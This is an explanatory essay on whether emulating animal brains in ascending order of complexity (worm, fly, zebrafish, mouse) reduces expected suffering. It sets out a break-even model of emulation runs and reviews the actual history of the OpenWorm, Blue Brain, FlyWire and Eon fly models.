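# Emulating Animal Brains in Order of Complexity: Does Starting with Worms and Flies Reduce Suffering?

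## Brain emulation and the proposal to start with small brains

Brain emulation is the attempt to reproduce an animal's nervous system in software, closely enough that the program behaves as the animal would and through the same internal processes. Researchers have had partial success with small animals, and some hope to reach the mouse and eventually the human. The work raises a moral problem if the program could suffer. Researchers tend to build many models that fail before one works, and some of the failures might suffer too. One proposal for limiting the harm is to emulate animals in order of complexity, starting with the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, then the fruit fly, the zebrafish, the mouse and finally primates. The proposal assumes that small animals suffer less than large ones (if they suffer at all) and that lessons learned on them will spare mammals some of the failed attempts,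 but both assumptions are open to dispute.

### Emulation and simulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the usual definitions of simulation and emulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results. An emulation also reproduces, at some chosen level of detail, the internal causal dynamics that produce those results.

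Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Suppose a system has a state x(t), receives inputs I and changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f once each state of one system is matched to a state of the other. No model of a brain could meet this standard strictly, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference at the start grows until the model and the original diverge. But real brains are noisy and still work, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer test, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation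 does something the original might equally well have done.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a diary. A language model trained on someone's diary may write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. This distinction also matters for suffering. A program that plays back a mouse's squeal gives little reason to suspect pain. It is much harder to judge a program in which the squeal has the same causes as in the mouse, whatever one thinks about sentient software in general.

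Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish several degrees of success in brain emulation. A functional brain emulation shows activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep. A species-generic emulation has the full range of behaviour and learning. An individual emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other, so that someone familiar with the animal could recognise it. Sandberg and Bostrom list a "mind emulation", one with subjective experience, as a separate achievement, but do not examine it because of the difficulties about consciousness.

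### What an emulation needs

Building one takes recordings of the living brain's activity, a map of its wiring, and a model whose parameters fit the data.

Calcium imaging records the most neurons at once. Researchers film neurons that carry a fluorescent indicator whose light tracks their activity, though usually too slowly to detect single spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal. Electrodes detect spikes but record only hundreds or a few thousand cells. Researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and watch how the others respond, which reveals cause and effect rather than only the correlations found by passive recording. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons simultaneously. The closest recordings cover about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the nervous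 system in *C. elegans*.

Making the wiring map, or connectome, requires a dead animal. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from one section to the next, and people correct its errors. The finished map shows which neurons connect to which, but very little about the molecules that determine how strong a connection is or how easily a neuron fires.

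The model has to fill those gaps. A modeller first chooses equations for the neurons. These may be as simple as the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires when it reaches a threshold, or detailed enough to track the opening and closing of ion channels. The connectome supplies the network. The modeller then adjusts the remaining numbers, such as the strengths of synapses, until the model's activity matches the recordings. Next, the modeller tests whether the model predicts recordings not used in the fitting, and whether it moves as the animal does when it controls a simulated or robotic body. If it fails either test, the modeller changes something and runs it again, so one finished emulation implies a large number of unfinished ones. Zanichelli and colleagues think that modellers can only find out which biological details an emulation needs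 by repeating this process.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies the report, give these figures for the five animals at the centre of the field:

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, adult | about 300 | about 6,200 | 0.002 mm³ |
| Zebrafish, larva of 5–7 days | about 100,000 | no figure yet | 0.08 mm³ |
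| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | about 50 million | 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse, adult | about 70 million | about 500 million per mm³ | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human, adult | about 86 billion | no figure yet | 1–1.5 million mm³ |

Multiplying synapse density by brain volume gives somewhere between 210 and 230 billion synapses for the mouse, though this is a rough figure because density varies across the brain. The larval zebrafish has fewer neurons than the fly, so ranking the animals strictly by neuron count would swap these two stages of the ascending order. Humans are the only primates in the table. Zanichelli and colleagues mention marmosets and rhesus macaques among the species they could not cover.

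The term "whole brain" has no settled definition. The report applies it to models with at least 90 percent of the neurons, while Zanichelli and colleagues' definition on the website requires 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume.

### Sentience and how to act without being sure of it

Sentience here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. It does not require intelligence or the ability to reflect on one's own experiences. There is no agreed test for sentience, and in *The Edge of Sentience* the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) proposes a way to make policy without one. He calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions affecting the system, and if that evidence is rich enough for people to identify risks to its welfare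 and design precautions. An investigation priority is a system that falls short of this, but that further research could plausibly show to be a candidate, and that human activity affects in ways that might call for precautions if it were one.

Under Birch's framework, it is reckless or negligent to create a risk of suffering for a sentience candidate without considering what precautions would be proportionate. Birch thinks informed democratic bodies, such as citizens' panels, should decide which precautions are proportionate, and he expects reasonable people to disagree about this.

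All adult vertebrates and adult insects are sentience candidates on Birch's list. Nematode worms (the group that includes *C. elegans*), insect larvae and gastropods such as snails are investigation priorities. Birch wants further research on vertebrates to concentrate on juveniles and larvae, so the status of the week-old zebrafish in the table is unsettled. The first step of the ascending order, from worm to fly, therefore crosses from investigation priorities to sentience candidates, and the fruit fly is in the same category as the mouse. This does not make a fly's possible suffering equal to a mouse's, because candidacy depends on the evidence that an animal feels anything, not on how much it feels. However, Birch warns against using brain size as a guide to sentience, and adds that emulations of animal brains could become sentient without being impressively intelligent.

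### Technical reasons for the order

The ascending order began as an engineering plan. Sandberg and Bostrom's milestones start with a eutelic organism, meaning one with a fixed set of cells, such as *C. elegans*. The next is an invertebrate that can learn, either a snail or an insect. If researchers trained the animal before scanning it, they could check whether the emulation retained the training. The list then moves to mammals without including any fish. Emulating mice or rats would show that the method works on mammalian anatomy. Emulating larger mammals would show how well memory and individuality survive and allow some investigation of safety before anyone attempted to emulate a human.

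Sandberg and Bostrom thought that freshwater snails and fruit flies might serve better than the worm, whose neurons are so small that physiologists have trouble measuring their electrical behaviour. Their stated considerations for choosing an animal were existing knowledge, the size of the research community, the likelihood of funding, academic impact and practical convenience. The workshop behind the roadmap deliberately avoided ethics.

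Seventeen years later the reasoning had changed little. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy in the worm, the fly and the larval zebrafish, where researchers can hope to measure nearly everything in the same individual and so learn how function follows from structure. They could then apply this knowledge to mammals, whose brains are too large to record in full. Success in small animals would also help to justify the cost of mammalian projects. The preface excludes ethical questions. Zanichelli and colleagues also want work on mammalian brain mapping and computing to proceed alongside the work on small animals, so the plan is not strictly sequential.

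### The analogy with laboratory animals

The welfare argument for emulating brains in order of complexity is an analogy with relative replacement, an idea from the ethics of animal experiments. *Replacement Alternatives*, a guidance page from the Canadian Council on Animal Care, describes this as replacing more sentient animals, such as vertebrates, with animals that current evidence suggests have a lower potential for feeling pain, and gives *C. elegans* as an example. Someone who accepts that rule for living animals has an obvious reason to extend it to emulated ones.

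The rule is often traced to Russell and Burch's *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (1959), which introduced the "three Rs" of replacement, reduction and refinement. But Russell and Burch used "relative replacement" differently, to mean experiments that still require animals but cause them no distress, for instance because the researchers keep them under deep anaesthesia or kill them painlessly and study their tissues. Absolute replacement requires no animals at any stage.

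Tannenbaum and Bennett (2015), in *Russell and Burch's 3Rs Then and Now*, trace how later guidelines came to attribute the "less sentient" version of replacement to the book, and argue that it is inconsistent with the original. In 1959, replacement meant using insentient material instead of conscious animals, so using a less sentient animal did not qualify. Russell and Burch even thought that a given level of distress was probably worse for a lower vertebrate than for a higher one, because the lower animal is less able to understand its situation or deal with it, and they asked that such animals receive "special consideration".

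A third usage lies somewhere between these two. *The 3Rs principles and genetic pain disenhancement* reports that the NC3Rs, Britain's national centre for the three Rs, uses "partial replacement" for research on animals that current science does not consider capable of suffering, such as fruit flies and nematodes. Birch's list of candidates includes adult insects, which conflicts with the NC3Rs' classification of fruit flies.

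The difference between these definitions matters in practice. Work on flies causes no suffering if they feel nothing, however much of it there is. But if they only feel less than mice, the amount of work matters, and using a very large number of flies could cause more suffering than using a small number of mice. In a passage that Tannenbaum and Bennett quote, Russell and Burch describe the total as each amount of pain or fear multiplied by the number of animals exposed to it, all added together.

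### Sandberg on emulated animals

Russell and Burch also counted electronic models of the nervous system as absolute replacements. They hoped experimenters could use these "primitive gadgets" to answer questions they might otherwise study by putting rats on electrified grids. In 1959, no one had to ask whether such models could suffer. Russell and Burch noted that the models had negligible fidelity to the nervous system as a whole, and that no one could match even the number of connections in a vertebrate brain with the components then available.

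An emulation is meant to reproduce a brain faithfully, and Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, starts from that aim in taking up the ethical questions that the workshop had left aside. In a publisher's release, Cision's *Can software suffer*, Sandberg describes an emulation as software with essentially the same internal causal structure as the original brain. If an animal's pain depends on that structure, the software might feel pain too, but nobody knows how to check. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) therefore treats the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people should treat them. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's working rule, which is to assume that an emulation may have the same mental life as the original and to treat it as the original would deserve.

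This argument for caution does not require believing that emulations suffer, but it works best for accurate emulations. A half-fitted model, with some of its synapses far too strong, may enter states that no living mouse has ever been in, which would make the mouse a poor guide to what the model feels, if it feels anything. Most of the runs on the way to a finished emulation will be of models like that. People can also do things to emulations that they can't do to animals. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg points out that an operator can run several copies of an emulation, stop it, delete it or restore it from a backup, and that this poses problems for many ethical systems.

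Under the principle of analogy, an emulation deserves the same concern as the original animal. The principle alone therefore doesn't favour any order, because an emulated fly is less of a worry than an emulated mouse only if a living fly deserves less concern than a living mouse. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap puts a snail or an insect before mice or rats, but they were describing what researchers might be able to build, so their order could be just as sensible if flies suffered more than mice.

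Sandberg and Bostrom in 2008, and Zanichelli and colleagues in 2025, adopt ascending order for technical reasons and do not defend it on welfare grounds. Sandberg's later work adds an ethical premise, the principle of analogy. Birch offers a way to decide which animals and programs call for precautions, but does not rank the stages of an emulation programme. To conclude from these works that ascending order reduces suffering, one must also accept the modern version of relative replacement, which Russell and Burch did not hold, and the engineers' expectation that what they learn from a fly will still be true of a mouse.

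## How expected suffering adds up across the stages

Starting with flies adds fly runs to the total and may save some mouse runs later. To compare the two, one needs the expected suffering of each stage, a stage being all the emulation work done on one kind of animal:

expected suffering = N × T × p × q × s

### The five factors

**N** is the number of runs. A run is one execution of an emulation from a starting state, so a parameter sweep that tries 10,000 settings of a model adds 10,000 to N. (Whether exact copies count separately is a further question.)

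**T** is the average simulated time per run, meaning how much of the animal's life the run reproduces. A computer might take an hour to simulate one second of brain activity, but the model goes through the same sequence of states as it would on a faster computer. If those states are what make it suffer, the slower computer should not make it suffer for longer. If researchers counted clock time instead, they could lower the total by repeating the same runs on faster hardware. T could vary enormously between experiments. *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) lists brain processes that range from events shorter than a millisecond to learning that takes years.

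**p** is the probability that the animal is sentient, and **q** is the probability that the emulation is sentient if the animal is. Their product is the probability that both are sentient. This leaves out the possibility that an emulation suffers even though the original animal feels nothing, which seems unlikely but is hard to rule out for a badly fitted model. The working rule that BioEdge quotes from Sandberg, which is to treat an emulation as having the original's mental life, in effect sets q to 1.

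**s** is the average suffering per unit of simulated time if the emulation is sentient, including the time when nothing bad is happening to it. The animal's welfare range, the distance between its best and worst possible states, gives a rough limit on s. *Welfare range estimates*, from the think tank Rethink Priorities, offers figures for this range but describes them as placeholders. If a published figure already includes the probability of sentience, multiplying it by p would count that uncertainty twice. Subjective speed also belongs in s, since a second might contain more experience for one species than for another. Birch thinks it should matter, but says that nobody knows how to include it.

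The product is exact only if the factors vary independently. If operators stop a run as soon as the model goes into something like a seizure, the worst runs will also be the shortest, and multiplying the averages will overstate the total.

In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo (2018) compares three principles for treating beings that may or may not be sentient. An "incautionary" principle permits people to treat them as insentient, which amounts to setting p × q to 0. A precautionary principle requires people to treat them as sentient, which amounts to setting it to 1. An expected value principle multiplies by the probability of sentience itself. Sebo finds the precautionary and expected value principles more plausible than the incautionary one. Of those two, only the expected value principle gives flies a discount for being less likely than mice to feel anything.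 Under the precautionary principle, only N, T and s can make the fly stage less bad.

The three Rs of animal research correspond to different parts of the formula. Reduction lowers N. Savulescu describes it in *The Six Principles, Philosophy, and Applying Human Ethics to Animals* as using only as many animals as statistical adequacy requires. Refinement lowers s. Replacement, in this case using flies instead of mice, is supposed to lower p and s, but it does not limit N.

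### When a small-animal stage pays for itself

Let h be the expected suffering of one run, so that h = T × p × q × s, and let t be the transfer, the share of mammalian runs that earlier work on a smaller animal makes unnecessary. Going straight to the mammal produces an expected total of

N(mammal) × h(mammal).

Starting with the small animal produces

N(small) × h(small) + (1 − t) × N(mammal) × h(mammal).

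The second total is lower only if

N(small) × h(small) < t × N(mammal) × h(mammal).

The left side is what the small-animal stage costs, and the right side is what it saves.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that emulating a mouse from scratch would take 1,000 runs, that fly work would make 30 percent of them unnecessary, and that a fly run is 1/1000 as bad as a mouse run. If one mouse run counts as one unit of expected suffering, the fly stage avoids 300 units and adds 0.001 per fly run, so it breaks even at 300,000 fly runs. The whole programme comes to 800 units with 100,000 fly runs and 1,200 with 500,000, compared with 1,000 without any fly work.

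The table shows how the limit of 300,000 moves when one factor changes tenfold and the others stay the same.

| Factor changed | Limit if ten times larger | Limit if ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Number of mouse runs | 3,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Transfer | impossible; 1,000,000 at the maximum, t = 1 | 30,000 |
| T, p, q or s for the fly | 30,000 | 3,000,000 |
| T, p, q or s for the mouse | 3,000,000 | 30,000 |
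| q for both animals together | 300,000 | 300,000 |

A probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 0.1 or less. The last row is there because q appears on both sides of the condition. Someone who doubts that software can suffer at all should expect less suffering from either order, but has no reason to change the order unless the doubt is stronger for one animal. Errors in the remaining factors multiply, so two tenfold errors in the same direction would put the limit at 3,000 runs or 30 million.

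A stage can also reduce expected suffering overall and still go on too long. Suppose the first 50,000 fly runs produce a transfer of 0.25, and another 150,000 raise it to 0.3. The whole stage causes 200 units of expected suffering and prevents 300, so it passes the test. But the second batch causes 150 units and prevents only 50, so the researchers should have stopped after the first 50,000 runs.

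With more than two stages, the saving from an early stage is the sum of its savings for every later animal. Worm work, for example, might spare some fly runs as well as some mouse runs. The saving for each later animal is the transfer to that animal multiplied by its number of runs and by h. The number of runs should include only those that would remain after the other early stages, or the same mouse run will be counted twice, once for the worm and once for the fly.

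### Choosing a unit

If we are unsure of the 1/1000 ratio in the example, the limit on fly runs depends on which animal's run we use as the unit. Suppose we think a fly run is equally likely to be 1/100 or 1/10,000 as bad as a mouse run. If we fix the mouse run at one unit, the average fly run counts as 0.00505 units, and the limit is about 59,400 fly runs. If we fix the fly run at one unit instead, the average mouse run counts as 5,050 units, and the limit is 1,515,000 fly runs, about 25 times higher, even though our beliefs are the same.

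This is a version of the two-envelopes problem, a puzzle in probability about averaging ratios. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* explains that the problem arises because giving an animal a larger value in one hypothesis has the same effect as making that hypothesis more probable. The remedy is to use a unit that means the same thing in both hypotheses. If we think we know roughly how bad a mouse run is and are uncertain only about the fly, the mouse is the better unit and the stricter limit is the right one. If we are unsure about both, it is much less clear what to do.

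### Whether the mammalian stage would happen anyway

Emulating a fly first may make it more likely that someone emulates a mouse, whereas the break-even condition assumes that someone will do so either way. Birch expects success with the worm to lead researchers on to flies, zebrafish and mice, and warns of an "explosion of suffering" if they then experiment on the emulations without limit. Success could also help justify the cost of mammalian projects, as Zanichelli and colleagues hope. After the company Eon Systems demonstrated a fly-brain model controlling a simulated body, the preprint *The Mousing Problem* (2026) described mouse and human brains as the declared next targets.

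To allow for this, let a be the probability of a mouse stage without fly work and b the probability with it. The fly stage then reduces expected suffering only if

N(fly) × h(fly) < (a − b × (1 − t)) × N(mouse) × h(mouse).

If the fly work raises the probability of a mouse stage from 50 to 80 percent and t is still 0.3, the bracket becomes 0.5 − 0.56, which is negative. Starting with flies would then increase expected suffering however few fly runs there were, even if flies felt nothing. At this value of t, the bracket is negative whenever fly work makes the mouse stage more than about 1.43 times as likely. Fly work could also make the mouse stage less likely, if fly emulations answered questions that researchers would otherwise have studied in mice.

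The formula also leaves out living animals. Birch sees an opportunity to replace animals in experiments with emulated brains, and someone who expects that to happen on a large scale might accept a programme that fails the break-even test.

### Adding suffering across animals

Comparing 300,000 fly runs with 300 mouse runs only makes sense if suffering in different animals can be added together. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck writes in *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* that this kind of reasoning requires assuming that value lies in the experiences of sentient creatures, that more value is always better, and that units of value can be added together and exchanged for one another.

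These premises lead to startling conclusions. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) suppose that an insect has one millionth of a human's capacity for good and bad experience. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so together they would have the capacity of ten trillion people, more than a thousand times the human population. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong leave open whether we should accept this conclusion or reject the premises because of it. An emulation programme could raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since running a small model many times takes little computing power.

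Birch objects to measuring the welfare of different species in a common unit. Birch argues that there are many possible rules for weighing one species against another and too little reason to prefer any of them, so experts who choose one are imposing their own values. The citizens' panels that Birch favours would ask whether a precaution is permissible in principle, does enough to reduce the risk, imposes no unnecessary burdens and is consistent with other decisions. Such a panel could consider the break-even calculation as evidence but would not have to follow it.

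Another alternative keeps the sum but gives more weight to suffering when the one who suffers is worse off. This seems to favour starting with flies. If a mouse can be in a far worse state than any fly, and its suffering therefore gets ten times the weight, the limit in the example rises to 3 million fly runs. On the most extreme version, sparing a single mouse run could justify any number of fly runs, provided each fly was better off than the mouse. But if we compare whole lives instead of moments, the flies may be the worst off and would then get priority, because a fly has a short life and perhaps very little capacity for pleasure.

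### Acting on expected value

Expected value calculations tend to favour helping large numbers of animals that might be sentient over small numbers that certainly are. Clatterbuck compares helping 100 million shrimp by 0.01 units each with helping 1,000 people by 40 units each. If shrimp have a 10 percent chance of being sentient, helping them has an expected value of 100,000 units, compared with 40,000 for helping the people. Someone who dislikes that result can adopt a different attitude to risk without claiming that shrimp matter less.

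One such attitude gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Suppose, in the example with 200,000 fly runs, that mice are certainly sentient, that flies have a 10 percent chance of being sentient, and that emulations can suffer if their originals can. A fly run that is 1/1000 as bad as a mouse run in expectation must then be 1/100 as bad if flies are sentient. Starting with flies produces 2,700 units of suffering if they are sentient and 700 if they aren't. The expected total is 900, less than the 1,000 from going straight to mice. In an illustration that Clatterbuck takes from the philosopher Lara Buchak, a cautious person squares the probability of getting the better outcome. The 0.9 probability that flies aren't sentient becomes 0.81, so the bad case gets a weight of 0.19 and the total rises to 1,080. This person would go straight to mice, and would accept the fly stage only if it took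 fewer than about 158,000 runs.

Clatterbuck also considers people who mainly want to avoid acting without effect or making things worse. They would help the humans instead of the shrimp. In the emulation case, their choice depends on the existing plan. If the plan is to go straight to mice, adding flies risks making things much worse, so under the same squaring rule they would not add them. If the plan is to begin with flies, they would keep that stage because dropping it would probably make things worse.

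Others treat probabilities below some threshold as zero and maximise expected value over the rest. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* examines this policy, which is attractive because maximising expected value can otherwise favour a gamble with almost no chance of success if the prize is large enough. If the probability that a worm emulation is sentient falls below the threshold, the worm stage adds no expected suffering, and even a tiny transfer justifies running it as often as researchers like. The fly is less likely to fall below the threshold, since Clatterbuck puts the probability of sentience in small invertebrates closer to 0.1 than to one in a billion. However, the threshold could apply to p, to q or to their product, and for a fly emulation p and q might each be above it while their product is below it.

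### Harms that no total can justify

Some people hold that we must never do certain things to a sentient being, whatever the benefit. Birch cites principles from the theologian Michael Banner, who chaired a British committee on animals in science. The first is that nobody should ever inflict harms of a certain degree and kind on an animal. The expected good can justify only lesser harms. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's theory of justice, as Clatterbuck describes it, similarly implies that every individual is entitled to a threshold level of various capacities, and that a benefit to one species cannot make up for a loss to another.

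If flies and mice both have such protections, and emulations share them, a severe enough harm to a fly emulation is wrong even if it would spare a thousand mice. The mouse runs are wrong too, so changing the order would not make the programme acceptable. If only vertebrates have these protections, researchers could work on worms and flies but would have to stop before the zebrafish, or find a way to emulate it without serious suffering. The transfer to mice would then be irrelevant, because the harmful mouse runs it could avoid would already be impermissible.

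A less absolute view sets a limit on acceptable risk. In *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) start from the widely accepted duty not to take excessive risks of causing gratuitous suffering, and treat a precautionary framework as a way to decide when a risk is large enough to require action. Applied to emulation, such a framework could require precautions for flies even when the fly stage easily passes the break-even test. But Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that appealing to precaution does not by itself settle which error to avoid. Someone most worried about harming flies would delay the fly stage, while someone most worried about harming mice would want to learn as much as possible from flies first.

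## The order in which animals have actually been mapped and emulated

Researchers have worked on the brains of worms, flies, fish, rodents and humans in parallel. They have neither emulated flies first nor gone straight to mice, the two options that the break-even condition compares. Large models of rodent cortex appeared years before the first model of a whole fly brain based on its real wiring. The wiring maps have followed the order from simple to complex brains more closely than the models have.

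### The worm

*C. elegans* came first. The biologist Sydney Brenner chose it for developmental biology because it was small and simple, and in 1986 John White and colleagues in Brenner's group published a nearly complete map of its wiring. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the map contains roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. White's group pieced it together from five worms, including a larva and a male. Their computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory and could not handle the work, so they traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed micrographs. The project took 15 years and cost about $5 million in 2025 dollars, or $16,500 per neuron.

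Modelling the worm proved harder than mapping it. An essay in Asterisk traces the attempts, starting with a 1991 model of the worm's crawling. Two more ambitious plans later that decade were never carried out. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that reacted to a poke on the head. The team knew which neurons connected to which, but not the electrical properties of the neurons or their connections, so they used machine learning to find values that made the virtual worm react like a real one.

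OpenWorm, a volunteer project to build a complete open-source simulation of a worm, grew out of a New Year's resolution that the engineer Giovanni Idili posted on Twitter in 2010. Idili chose *C. elegans* because it has the simplest brain available, and by early 2011 he had assembled a team with Stephen Larson, then a graduate student in neuroscience. Their software can represent the worm's 302 neurons as simple integrate-and-fire units or as branching cells with many ion channels. The simulated neurons drive the muscles of a simulated body that crawls.

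In OpenWorm's main simulation, though, information flows only from the neurons to the body, so the virtual worm does not sense its surroundings. It can't follow a chemical trail, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels directly, so the project had to estimate others from related channels in different species. Asterisk reports that OpenWorm has made no substantial progress towards a scientific whole-brain simulation in the past ten years, because the data do not exist. A parallel project at MIT, Nemaload, was meant to collect such data by using light to switch neurons on and off in living worms. Its founder, David Dalrymple, wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020, but he gave up the project in 2012.

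The most complete worm model since then is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It builds on OpenWorm's cell shapes and body but adds the missing feedback, so that the body's movement changes what the worm senses and what it senses affects its neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the model as having 136 detailed neurons with 14 types of ion channel, and a soft body with 96 muscles. Zhao and colleagues checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and assigned properties to the rest by functional group. They then adjusted the connections until the correlations between neurons resembled those in recordings of living worms. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. But it has less than half of a real worm's neurons and only one kind of behaviour. Like every other worm model so far, it also leaves out neuropeptides,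 signalling molecules that real worms rely on heavily.

The worm is the simplest animal on the list, yet its emulation is still unfinished forty years after its wiring was mapped. Part of the reason is that a small nervous system can still be hard to record. Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report, points out in the essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that a crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its width every second, while its body twists into shapes that no current tracking algorithm can follow. Most of its neurons also use graded signals instead of spikes, which makes it harder to generalize from the worm to other animals. If researchers had insisted on finishing the worm first, they would not yet have started on the fly.

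### Rodent cortex

Other researchers had started on mammals long before. In 2015 the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, published its model of a small block of young rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Rat cortex suited the project because Markram's laboratory had spent years recording from slices of it. By then Markram had also won about €1 billion from the European Union for the Human Brain Project. Its declared aim in 2013 was to simulate a human brain, which it failed to do.

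No one had a wiring map of rat cortex, so the Blue Brain team generated one. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a later version, which Reimann and colleagues released in 2024. The software first places cell bodies of 60 types at the densities found in real tissue, then gives each cell a branching shape and a set of ion channels tuned to match recordings from brain slices. It creates a possible connection wherever the output branch of one neuron passes close enough to the input branch of another, then deletes most of these connections until the number of synapses looks realistic. This version has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses.

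The method produces a cortex that could exist but probably never has. Critics such as the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac object that its wiring is accurate only in a statistical sense. Matching some recordings does not prove the model correct, because quite different settings can produce similar activity. The model also lacks the rest of the brain, and its builders replaced much of the missing input with electrical noise. Where they had no rat data, they used data from mice. They tested the model with simulated whisker movements, although it represents a part of the cortex that does not specialise in whiskers.

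The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, took a similar approach to the mouse. In 2020, Billeh and colleagues published a model of a column of visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones to prevent odd behaviour at the edges. A separate module converts films into the spikes that the cortex would receive from the eyes through the thalamus. The team adjusted the connections, layer by layer, until the neurons fired at rates similar to those recorded with electrodes in living mice. They had no complete wiring map either.

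### The first whole fly brain with real wiring

In early attempts at the fly, in 2019 and 2022, two groups modelled about 15 percent of its neurons and guessed the connections from which cells lay close together. FlyWire, a map of an adult female fly's brain published in October 2024, changed the field. Software traced the neurons, and proofreaders spent 33 person-years correcting the traces.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model the same year. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, among them Shiu, the team started with the 127,400 neurons that proofreaders had checked and the more than 50 million synapses between them. They modeled every neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, with electrical constants from earlier fly studies. They then classed each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory based on the chemical messenger that another team's software had predicted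 it releases. Neurons that release acetylcholine excite their targets, while those that release GABA or glutamate inhibit them. The model also treats neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine as excitatory, which is a considerable simplification because these chemicals do much more than excite.

The strength of the connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j* is then

w(i, j) = sign(i) × number of synapses from i to j × W.

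W, the strength of each synapse, is the same everywhere, so a neuron with twenty synapses onto another has four times the effect of one with five. W was the only number the team had to fit, and they chose it so that firing the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second drove MN9, a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, to about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

To run an experiment, the modellers make a set of sensory neurons fire and see which other neurons respond. They can also silence a neuron and repeat the run. Shiu and colleagues compared 164 predictions about feeding and grooming with experiments on real flies, in which they used calcium imaging and switched particular neurons on or off. The model was right 91 percent of the time. It also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons would suppress feeding.

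The result is striking for a model with one adjustable number, but the model is not a digital fly. Its neurons don't fire until the experimenter stimulates some of them, whereas a real brain is always active. It has no gap junctions, hormones or learning, and this version has no body. Schons compares the state of the art to modelling a bird's wingbeat in a constant wind. Zanichelli and colleagues list a fly brain with normal background activity among the things nobody has yet built.

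### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, whose team includes Shiu, connected this model to a virtual body. In its demonstration, a virtual fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026) acknowledges that much of this came from other people's work. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing 87-joint model that researchers built from an X-ray scan of a fly. A physics engine calculates its movements.

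The program goes round a loop with four parts:

1. Events in the virtual world activate particular sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads through the connectome.
3. A few of the neurons that carry commands to the body set simple instructions, such as how fast to walk or how sharply to turn.
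4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

Brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds of simulated time, which Eon concedes may be too slow for some behaviours.

The third part involves the most guesswork. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which run from the brain to the nerve cord, but Eon reads only a handful. Two control steering, another sets the forward speed, others start grooming, and MN9 starts feeding. Nobody knows exactly how sharply the fly should turn for a given number of extra spikes in a steering neuron, so the team chose these conversions by hand. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

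The analogy is fair because much of the walking comes from the controllers, not the connectome. A convincing video is therefore weak evidence of emulation. Eon also added a second published model to handle vision, but calls its output "decorative" for now because it barely affects what the fly does. The fly cannot yet flee from an approaching object, and hunger, learning and hormones are largely missing. Eon warns against taking the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can reproduce a fly's full behaviour. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* adds that Eon had released code for the brain model, which was already public science, but not for the connection to the body.

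Eon next aims to emulate the mouse brain, within two years according to The Decoder, and then the human brain. This order ascends in complexity but skips fish and monkeys.

### Flies with nerve cords

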